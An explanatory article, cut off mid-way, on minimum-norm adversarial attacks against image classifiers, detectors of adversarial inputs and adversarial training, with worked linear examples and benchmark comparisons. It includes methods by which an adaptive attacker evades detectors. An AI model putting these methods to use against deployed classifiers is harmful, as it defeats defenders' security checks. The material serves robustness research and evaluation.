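# Smallest-perturbation attacks on classifiers, and what pushing adversarial points further from the original does for detection

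## Background: distance, decision boundaries and detectors

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An attacker who wants a classifier to err unnoticed can start from an input that it labels correctly and look for a small change that makes the label wrong. The starting input is the *original*, the change is the *perturbation*, and the result is an *adversarial point* (usually called an "adversarial example" in the literature). A *minimum-norm attack* searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Defenders can respond by changing the classifier so that the smallest successful perturbation is larger, usually through adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. They hope that a more distant adversarial point will take the attacker more effort to produce and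 that a *detector*, a check that flags suspect inputs, will catch it more easily, but the second does not follow from the first.

### Scores, boundaries and norms

A neural network that sorts images into ten classes takes in a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. It outputs ten scores, called *logits*, one per class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the label switches because the top two logits tie. With only two classes, the difference between the two logits is enough to determine the label, and the boundary is where it equals zero.

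The *minimal distance* of an original is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. A small example shows how much this distance depends on the definition of size. A classifier takes inputs with two features, a and b, and computes the score 3a + 4b − 5. It picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. At the original (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and the attacker has to bring it down to zero.

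If we measure size by straight-line length, a step of length one lowers the score most when it points opposite to the weights (3, 4). It then lowers the score by the length of the weight vector, √(9 + 16) = 5, so lowering the score from 20 to 0 takes a step of length 4. That step is (−2.4, −3.2), which lands on (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) gives the general rule that, for linear scores, the distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. It describes the attack as a projection of the original point onto the boundary.

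If size means the largest change to any single feature, the attacker can change every feature by that amount without making the perturbation larger. Lowering both a and b by t lowers the score by 7t, so lowering it by 20 takes t = 20/7, about 2.86. If size means the sum of the changes, the attacker should change only b, because it has the larger weight.

| Norm | What it measures | Minimal distance from (3, 4) | A perturbation that attains it |
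|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 1 | (0, −5) |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one feature | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−2.86, −2.86) |

"The closest adversarial point" is defined only relative to a norm, and on images the choice of norm is visible. Biggio and Roli (2017) describe in *Wild Patterns* how attacks that keep the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm small change all the pixels a little, which resembles faint blurring, while ℓ1 attacks change a few pixels a lot, which leaves something like salt-and-pepper noise.

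A high score also doesn't guarantee that a point is far from the boundary. Multiplying every number in the example's score formula by ten raises the score at (3, 4) to 200, but it doesn't move the boundary, so the ℓ2 distance is still 4.

A point exactly on the boundary is a tie between classes, so an attack goes slightly past it. The point's *depth* is its distance past the boundary. If the attacker in the example continues in the same direction to (0, 0), the score falls to −5, the perturbation has ℓ2 size 5, and the depth is 1.

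With more than two classes, the attacker also has to choose which kind of error to aim for. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives the one the attacker chose, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The nearest point with any wrong label is at least as close as the nearest point with a chosen wrong label, so results from the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

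For neural networks, the decision boundary is curved and no formula gives the minimal distance to it. Attackers instead search step by step for a nearby adversarial point. The distance they find is only an upper bound on the minimum, because a better search might find a closer point.

### Where the objective came from

The idea of finding the lowest-cost way to evade a classifier predates the current wave of neural networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which a spammer pays a cost for each feature of an email that he changes. It defined the "minimum cost camouflage" of a spam email as the lowest-cost altered version that the filter accepts as innocent. The spammer leaves the email unchanged if this camouflage would cost more than he gains from getting through. This already gives a reason to push adversarial points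 further from the original, because raising the cost of evasion far enough makes a rational attacker give up.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer can only send test messages and see which ones get through. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and let the attacker add or remove words from a list of 23,000. When the attack got started, it needed a median of 23 word changes against one type of filter and 10 against the other, and more than half the time the number of changes was within 17% of the minimum possible. They also proved that when features are continuous and the size of an attack is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the smallest attack needs to change only one feature, the one whose weight in the filter is largest relative to its weight in that sum.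 The ℓ1 row of the table is an instance of this result.

According to Biggio and Roli, researchers had proposed by 2010 to spread a spam filter's weight more evenly over its features, so that a spammer would have to change more words. This defence was an early attempt to increase the minimal distance.

In 2013, two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks, for different reasons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced a chosen label while keeping every pixel value valid. They expected it to alter the depicted object noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible. The group coined the term "adversarial examples".

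Biggio, Corona and colleagues came from computer security and had malicious PDF files in mind when they wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They rejected the smallest perturbation as a goal because an input that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the defender shifts the decision threshold slightly. Their attacker instead goes as deep as possible into the wrong class while staying within a fixed distance of the original.

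### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

The two papers from 2013 pose the attack in two ways, both still in use. A *minimum-norm attack* looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong. A *fixed-budget attack* sets a maximum perturbation size, ε, and looks for the strongest error within it. In the linear example, an ℓ2 budget of ε lets the attacker lower the score by at most 5ε. With ε = 3, the score falls only to 5 and the attack fails. With ε = 5, it reaches −5, well past the boundary.

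Defenders usually report *robust accuracy at ε*, the share of originals that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of size at most ε. Plotting it against ε gives the *robustness–perturbation curve*. Minimal distances determine this curve, because its height at ε is the share of originals whose minimal distance exceeds ε (misclassified originals count as distance zero).

Comparing classifiers at a single value of ε can mislead. Suppose classifier A has a minimal distance of 3 on all five of its test images, and classifier B has distances of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. At ε = 2, A scores 100% and B 60%. At ε = 4, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%. Rankings of real models also change with ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) re-ranked published defences at values of ε other than the one used by RobustBench, a standard public ranking. Seventeen defences for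 small colour photographs moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm. Their measurements still depend on the strength of the attack, as with any search. An attack can only overestimate the minimal distance, so a weak one makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial points should be minimally perturbed. They argue partly that smallest perturbations support guarantees only against an average level of distortion. That is a fair criticism of a paper that reports only a mean distance. In the toy example, B has the higher mean distance, 3.4 against 3, but loses 40% of its images to very small changes. The criticism is weaker when researchers keep the distance for each image, as Scionis and colleagues do, because the full curve can be computed from those distances. The other part of the complaint stands. A point of almost no depth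 is fragile, and an attacker who expects a shifted threshold or a detector has reason to go deeper.

### The image sets

Most of the experiments use four collections of images.

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- SVHN: colour images of house-number digits from street photographs, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, also 32 × 32 pixels.
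- ImageNet: more than a million photographs, in the version most researchers use, sorted into 1,000 classes and much larger than the others.

Distances are not directly comparable across datasets or norms. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each of them by 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 92. The same change to each number in an ImageNet image would give a much larger ℓ2 norm because there are more pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that MNIST behaves differently from CIFAR-10 under attack, and warned against judging a defence on MNIST alone.

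### Detectors and what the attacker knows about them

A detector may be a separate program that inspects each input, or part of the classifier, which can then reject an input as suspect instead of assigning it a class. Two numbers describe its performance. The *true positive rate* is the share of adversarial points that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold, so a defender can lower the threshold to catch more adversarial points, at the expense of more false positives.

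A detector's detection rate and false-positive rate are therefore of little use separately. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset the detectors' designers had made no claims about, and found that catching 70% of adversarial points meant flagging 40% of legitimate images. If 100 images in 10,000 are adversarial, such a detector catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 3,960 of the 9,900 legitimate images.

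Adding a detector to an unchanged classifier cannot bring the nearest useful adversarial point closer. The attacker now needs an input that the classifier labels wrongly *and* the detector lets through, and the second condition only removes candidates. How many it removes depends on whether the attacker takes the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner, building on a scheme from Biggio and colleagues, distinguish three cases:

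- An unaware attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know that a detector exists.
- A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the result transfers, as it often does between models.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector's parameters and optimises against classifier and detector together.

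An attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it is *adaptive*. Terms vary between authors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" to describe knowledge of the whole system, and classes adaptive attacks as white-box. An attacker can also have white-box access to a classifier but not know about its detector, and many encouraging results come from that situation.

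Such results are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. Biggio and Roli give an example from malware detection, where Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier. Šrndić and Laskov credited the nonlinearity, but their strategy suited linear classifiers. The apparent robustness disappeared once researchers used a gradient-based attack against nonlinear ones.

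### A detector never receives the original

The size of a perturbation is the distance between the original input and the modified one. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) states the usual assumption that the attacker holds the clean input and modifies it within set limits, so the attacker can measure this distance. A detector cannot, because it receives only the submitted input. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner define, for example, are functions of the submitted image alone.

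In the linear example, suppose somebody submits a point just past (0.6, 0.8). The point may have started at (3, 4) and moved a distance of 4, started at (0.9, 1.2) and moved 0.5, or be a legitimate input that nobody has changed. A detector has to return the same answer in all three cases because it receives the same input. With access to the classifier, it can work out the point's depth, meaning its distance from the boundary, but not its distance from the original.

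A detector therefore has to infer tampering from some side effect. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a second network on the classifier's internal features. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) relies on noise removal disrupting adversarial perturbations more than real image content, so a label that changes after cleaning suggests tampering. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) comes closest to measuring the perturbation itself, using a network to estimate it from the submitted image. Detection accuracy reached 100% on attacks with large perturbations, but the estimate is still a guess from one image, and subtracting it did not restore the classifier's accuracy to its level on the originals.

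A perturbation's side effects do not necessarily grow with its size. Biggio and Roli describe a defence for the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. The defence rejected images whose internal features lay far from those of any training example, but it worked only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the attacker could make an image's features match those of the target class, so the defence no longer rejected it, although the image still did not look like the target object.

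An adaptive attacker can also suppress a side effect on purpose, sometimes with a trade-off. The detector in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) measures how sharply neighbouring pixel values differ across an image, without access to the classifier. The paper concedes that an attacker who optimises against this measure can bring it close to its normal value, but would have fewer successful attacks or need a larger ℓ∞ budget.

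## How an attacker finds the nearest misclassified point

Call the original x, its correct label y and the perturbation δ. A minimum-norm attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: label(x + δ) ≠ y, and x + δ is a valid input.

An image is valid if every pixel value is between 0 and 1, and a limit like this can change the smallest perturbation. In the linear example, where the score is 3a + 4b − 5 and the original is (3, 4), the smallest ℓ1 perturbation lowers b by 5, to −1. If features cannot be negative, the attacker can lower b by only 4, which reduces the score by 16. The attacker must then lower a by 4/3 to remove the remaining 4, so the ℓ1 distance rises from 5 to about 5.33.

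If the classifier's score is linear, a formula gives the nearest misclassified point directly. A neural network alternates weighted sums with nonlinear functions over many layers. If the nonlinear function is the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions, with different weights in each. The decision boundary then consists of many flat pieces. The formula gives the distance to any one piece, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which piece is nearest.

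*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes finding the nearest misclassified point as a non-convex and NP-hard problem. Because it is non-convex, a search can stop at a point that no small move improves, even though a closer adversarial point exists elsewhere. Because it is NP-hard, no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Exact methods exist for some networks but are far too slow for large ones.

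An attacker who knows the network's weights relies on gradients. The gradient of a score gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient describes the network only near the current point, so the attacker takes a step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

### Treating the boundary as flat

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the linear solution. For a score f(x) with weights w, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is

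δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w.

In the example this is −(20/25) · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), as before. For a network, DeepFool uses the gradient at the current point in place of w and jumps to where the score would reach zero if the network were linear. The true score there is usually not zero, so the attack recomputes the gradient and jumps again until the label changes. The jumps tend to end on the boundary, so DeepFool then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

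With many classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the correct one. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients, then moves the input toward the nearest boundary. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. For example, if that class has a logit gap of 2 and a gradient difference of length 1, its boundary is at an estimated distance of 2, while a class with a gap of 6 and a gradient difference of length 6 has a boundary at a distance of 1.

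DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 12% for the fast gradient sign method, an earlier single-step attack. But DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the *current* point to the boundary, and after the first step nothing pulls the search back towards the original image.

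In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured how close DeepFool comes to finding the smallest perturbation. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient there should be 1. The cosine for DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.89 on a small, simple network but 0.14 on a deeper CIFAR-10 network. The perturbations were also larger than necessary, and the researchers could typically shrink them by about a tenth before the correct label came back.

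SuperDeepFool adds a projection to DeepFool. Once DeepFool reaches a misclassified point, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient at that point. Suppose an attack on the linear example has arrived at (−1, 2), where the score is −3 + 8 − 5 = 0. The perturbation is (−4, −2), with length 4.47. Its component along the weights (3, 4) is (−2.4, −3.2), with length 4, which is the true minimum distance to the boundary. One projection is not enough on a curved boundary, so the attack alternates between DeepFool and projection. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the median distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Projecting three times in a row did worse than projecting once, perhaps because each projection shortens the perturbation and can undo progress towards the boundary.

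### Trading distance against class scores

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the condition on the label into a penalty. The attacker picks a target class t. With Z(x′)ᵢ as the logit of class i at the modified input x′, the ℓ2 attack is:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term is the squared distance. The second measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, the second term falls to zero once the two scores are equal, and raising the target's score further doesn't reduce it. The constant c sets the weight given to the label relative to distance.

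The linear example has only two classes, so the difference between the logits is the score. A step of length s directly against the weights changes the score to 20 − 5s. The attack minimises s² + c(20 − 5s), with the second term fixed at zero once the score reaches zero. With c = 1, the minimum is at s = 2.5, where the score is still 7.5, so the attack fails. With c = 1.6 or more, the minimum is at s = 4, which is the correct distance to the boundary.

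On a linear classifier, then, any sufficiently large c would work. On a network, a large c makes the search end further from the original image than necessary, because the early steps follow whichever direction lowers f fastest and largely ignore distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a larger value after each failure and a smaller one after each success. In their tests they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

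They also compared seven candidates for f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one earlier attacks had used, was the worst. It depends on the probabilities that the network computes from its logits. These probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image, while the logits change much more evenly over the search. The gradient of cross-entropy was roughly 500,000 times larger at the adversarial point than at the original, so no single c could suit both ends of the search.

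To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and searches over v. The ℓ∞ norm penalises only the largest change, so the search kept shrinking one pixel's change while another's grew. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributed least, until the attack failed with the remaining pixels.

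The parameter κ sets the margin by which the target class must lead before f stops falling. In the linear example, κ = 5 moves the adversarial point to (0, 0), where the score is −5 and the distance from the original is 5 instead of 4. In general the distance is (20 + κ)/5, so each extra unit of margin adds 0.2 to the distance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a larger margin makes the adversarial point less fragile.

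The margin is measured in logits, which have no fixed scale. If every number in the example's score formula were ten times larger, κ = 5 would give a depth of only 0.1. Experiments that use κ = 5 on different networks may therefore test quite different depths. An attacker who expects a detector may want a large κ, or add a term that penalises detection to the objective.

This attack succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried, and its ℓ0 and ℓ2 perturbations were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that it took 90,000 gradient computations per image to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 0.12 on a CIFAR-10 network, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 with only 25 gradient computations.

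### Walking along the boundary

The attacks so far start at the original image and search outward for a misclassified point. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) instead starts from the nearest image in the dataset that the classifier assigns to another class. It uses binary search on the straight line between that image and the original to locate the boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

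Suppose the attack in the linear example starts at (−3, 1), where the score is −10. The line from this point to the original, (3, 4), crosses the boundary at (−1, 2), which is 4.47 units from the original. Moving 2 units along the boundary to (0.6, 0.8) reduces that distance to 4.

On a network, the attack solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It treats the boundary as flat near the current point and looks for the point on that flat surface closest to the original. The new point must have valid pixel values and lie within a set radius of the current one, because the flat approximation is reliable only nearby. The area within this radius is called the trust region, and the radius is the attack's one important setting.

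Staying on the boundary can help against some defended networks, whose gradients are close to zero around legitimate images. An attack that starts at a legitimate image then has little gradient to follow. The gradient is more likely to be informative near the boundary, where the top two classes have nearly equal scores.

The *Fast Adaptive Boundary* (FAB) attack of Croce and Hein combines this idea with DeepFool. In each round it approximates the boundary near the current point as flat, projects both the current point and the original onto this approximation, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The projection from the original gives the shorter perturbation, but the approximation may be poor that far from the current point, so FAB gives it less weight when the current point is already close to the boundary. After every success it moves a tenth of the way back towards the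 original and continues from there. A final search along the line to the original removes any overshoot.

Croce and Hein also prove that multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result. The constant cancels because FAB uses distances, in which the score and its gradient scale together.

Brendel and colleagues' idea of starting at a misclassified point and moving towards the original comes from the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced it for an attacker who can submit inputs and see only the resulting label. The attack repeatedly proposes a small random move along the boundary followed by a small step towards the original, and keeps the proposal if the label is still wrong. According to *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, it finds perturbations as small as those found by the best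 gradient-based attacks of the time. Hiding the gradients, or even the scores, therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can submit enough inputs.

### Adjusting the radius

Another approach is to fix a radius, look for a misclassified point at that distance, and adjust the radius according to the result. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (DDN). The gradient sets only the direction of the perturbation. Its length is set separately, growing by a small percentage after each step if the perturbed point is still classified correctly and shrinking by the same percentage if it is misclassified.

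In the linear example, a radius of 3.9 gives a score of 0.5, so the label is still correct. With a rate of 5%, the radius then grows to 4.095. The score becomes −0.475 and the attack succeeds, so the radius shrinks to 3.89. The search keeps crossing the boundary in this way and saves the smallest perturbation that succeeded. It needs no constant c and no binary search, and Rony and colleagues got results comparable to Carlini and Wagner's in as few as 100 steps.

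FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm, 2021) extends DDN to the other norms. If the current point is misclassified, FMN shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it expands the radius. These changes get smaller as the search goes on, so the search crosses the decision boundary in smaller steps.

Sparse perturbations are especially difficult to find because the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixel values, has no useful gradient. Any change to a value, however small, adds 1 to the count. σ-zero (2025), by Cinà, Villani and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth function that adds δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) for each value i. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the label is wrong, which removes more changes, and lowers it when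 the label is correct again.

For ℓ1, the linear theory predicts that the smallest attack changes only one feature. Attacks on image networks can be less concentrated. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) capped the change to any single value while keeping the total ℓ1 budget the same. On ordinary networks, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. In the ordinary networks, many pixels presumably have similar influence on the scores, so spreading the perturbation barely weakens the attack. Two perturbations of the same ℓ1 size can therefore look very different to a person or a detector.

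### Every measured distance is an upper bound

Any of these searches can miss a closer point, so measured distances alone cannot prove that a defence has pushed adversarial points further from the original. A defence that only makes the search miss closer points produces the same measurements.

Defensive distillation was an early defense that blocked gradient-based attacks. The defender trains one network, uses its output probabilities as labels for a second, and divides the logits by a large constant T while training both. The second network is then used without the division, so its logits are about T times larger than normal. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 without distillation. Logits this large push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that a computer rounds their gradients to zero. Existing attacks relied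 on those gradients, and their success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the logits, so it still succeeded on every image against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with an undefended network. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This is a fair judgement of the claimed protection, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled.

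Carlini and Wagner's own attack later had the same problem. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24 with that attack, 1.59 with DDN and 1.15 with their own. Anyone using only the first attack would have overestimated the distance almost threefold. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network the three attacks differed little (0.75, 0.73 and 0.72), so an attack that looks reliable on one network may fail badly on another. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a more extreme case on a different robust MNIST network, where Carlini and Wagner's attack found an adversarial point for only 4.63% of images and SuperDeepFool found one for all of them.

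A weak attack can also mismeasure how robustness changes during training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial points from the fast gradient sign method and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method showed a larger benefit than DeepFool did, and it missed a loss of robustness after the first round of extra training.

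### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Researchers who propose an attack choose the networks, settings and amount of computation when they compare it with others, so these vary between papers. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these differences. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, then a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack had at most 2,000 queries per image, with every forward or backward pass counted as one query. The benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because many implementations return only the last one.

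To score an attack, they compare its robustness–perturbation curve with the curve from the smallest distance that *any* attack found for each image. Suppose these smallest distances are 1 and 3 for two images, and an attack finds 1.5 and 3. Up to ε = 3, the area under the best curve is 1 + ½ · 2 = 2, and the area under the attack's curve is 1.5 + ½ · 1.5 = 2.25. For an attack that never succeeded, the area would be 3. The score is the share of the possible reduction in area that the attack achieved, here (3 − 2.25)/(3 − 2) = 75%.

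σ-zero came first for ℓ0 on both datasets, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. DDN came first for ℓ2 on both. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ rankings were closer, and the strongest attacks there included several versions of APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Almost all the leading attacks separate the direction of a step from the size of the gradient, as DDN does, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. DeepFool was among the worst for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with 40.6% in one library and 32.3% in another, which fits the faults that its successor was designed to correct.

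The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. APGD for ℓ1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original implementation and about 26% in a widely used library. The library's version made five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. For ℓ2 on ImageNet, the original implementation scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used a different loss by default, scored 95.9%.

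The attack from Brendel and colleagues beat nearly every competitor in their own tests, but in a later test it found an adversarial point for only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, so the failures more likely came from a faulty implementation or a bad starting point than from a weakness in the idea. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code crashes unless every starting point is already misclassified.

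The scores measure each attack against the smallest distances that any attack in the comparison found, so an attack could score 100% even if all its distances were larger than the true minimum. No attack reached 100%, which means that even the best ones missed closer points that others found.

### Combining attacks

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues built on this observation. If different attacks succeed on different images, an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest distance for each image. They used seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius during a single run. They ran each attack in its plain version and towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and they ran most of the attacks from five random starting points.

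Running every attack would take too much computation, so a greedy procedure chooses which ones to combine. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the AttackBench score most per added query. This produced combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, which were selected on 17 published defences and tested on 13 others. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the combinations did not depend much on the particular defences used to choose them.

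The table gives the number of held-out defences, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one ε.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack's |
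| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest gap at the usual ε was for an ImageNet defence under ℓ2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the norm most defences and evaluations have focused on, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger.

The whole-curve column is less direct evidence than the other columns. AutoAttack doesn't output distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. The largest combination also used more queries than AutoAttack needed on any of these defences. But under ℓ2, the 4,000-query version was already at least as strong as AutoAttack at the usual ε on all 13 defences, and the same 4,000 queries also give the whole curve.

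They then used the largest combination to measure all 30 defences under all four norms. To rank the defences without choosing an ε, they divided the area under each defence's curve by the area under an ideal curve, built from the largest distance any defence achieved on each image. Pushing adversarial points outward in one norm may leave them close in another. A CIFAR-10 defence trained against ℓ∞ perturbations came first of 20 under ℓ∞, with 87.7% of the ideal area, but 14th under ℓ1, with 25.5%. Another, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, came first under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ∞.

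The defences' order also depended on ε within a norm. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ as ε varied, in addition to the shifts on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. Some of this movement is probably noise, since the defences' accuracies are close together at very small or very large ε, and a few images out of 1,000 can reorder them. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of defences change places under ℓ∞ past AutoAttack's usual ε. They show a clearer case under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, where a defence trained against three norms at once trails another by more than 11 percentage points at the usual ε of 0.5 but overtakes it at larger values.

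One suggested shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one is to test the new one with fewer queries. More queries can only lower a curve, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established one's after 12,000, further attacks on the new defence cannot reverse the order. This ranking applies only to the measured curves, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might still lower it below the new defence's.

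Another gap in the pool, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, is that every attack in it follows gradients. A defence that makes its gradients useless could therefore keep a high curve at any number of queries. AutoAttack includes one attack that works without gradients, and the researchers propose adding such attacks to their pool.

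## The case for pushing adversarial points outward

The argument for pushing adversarial points outward has two steps. First, training can increase the minimal distance of most originals. Second, the larger perturbation an attacker then needs gives a detector more signal. If both hold, an attacker with a small perturbation budget finds no adversarial point, and one with a large budget is easier to detect. Researchers have much better evidence for the first step than for the second.

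### Training against the worst perturbation

The standard form of adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, puts an attack inside the training loop. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, write it as a min–max problem:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; w) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Here w is the network's weights, and L is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the perturbed input paired with the correct label.

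The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss. If a step leaves the budget, PGD moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed one. The network changes with every update, so the attack has to run again for every batch of images.

In the linear example, where the score is 3a + 4b − 5, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. An ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the score by at most 5ε, so an original at distance d from the boundary has a worst-case score of 5(d − ε). Ordinary training can reduce the loss on correctly classified inputs by scaling up all the numbers in the formula, which raises their scores without moving the boundary. Under adversarial training, this works only for originals further than ε from the boundary. With ε = 3, an original at distance 2 has a worst-case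 score of −5, and multiplying by ten makes it −50, which increases the loss. Training has to move the boundary to get that score above zero.

On a real network, PGD only approximates the maximum, so training doesn't guarantee that every perturbation within ε fails. Many defenders also train on an equal mix of perturbed and unmodified images. Stutz and colleagues note that this usually improves accuracy on unmodified images but weakens robustness.

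### A separate distance for each original

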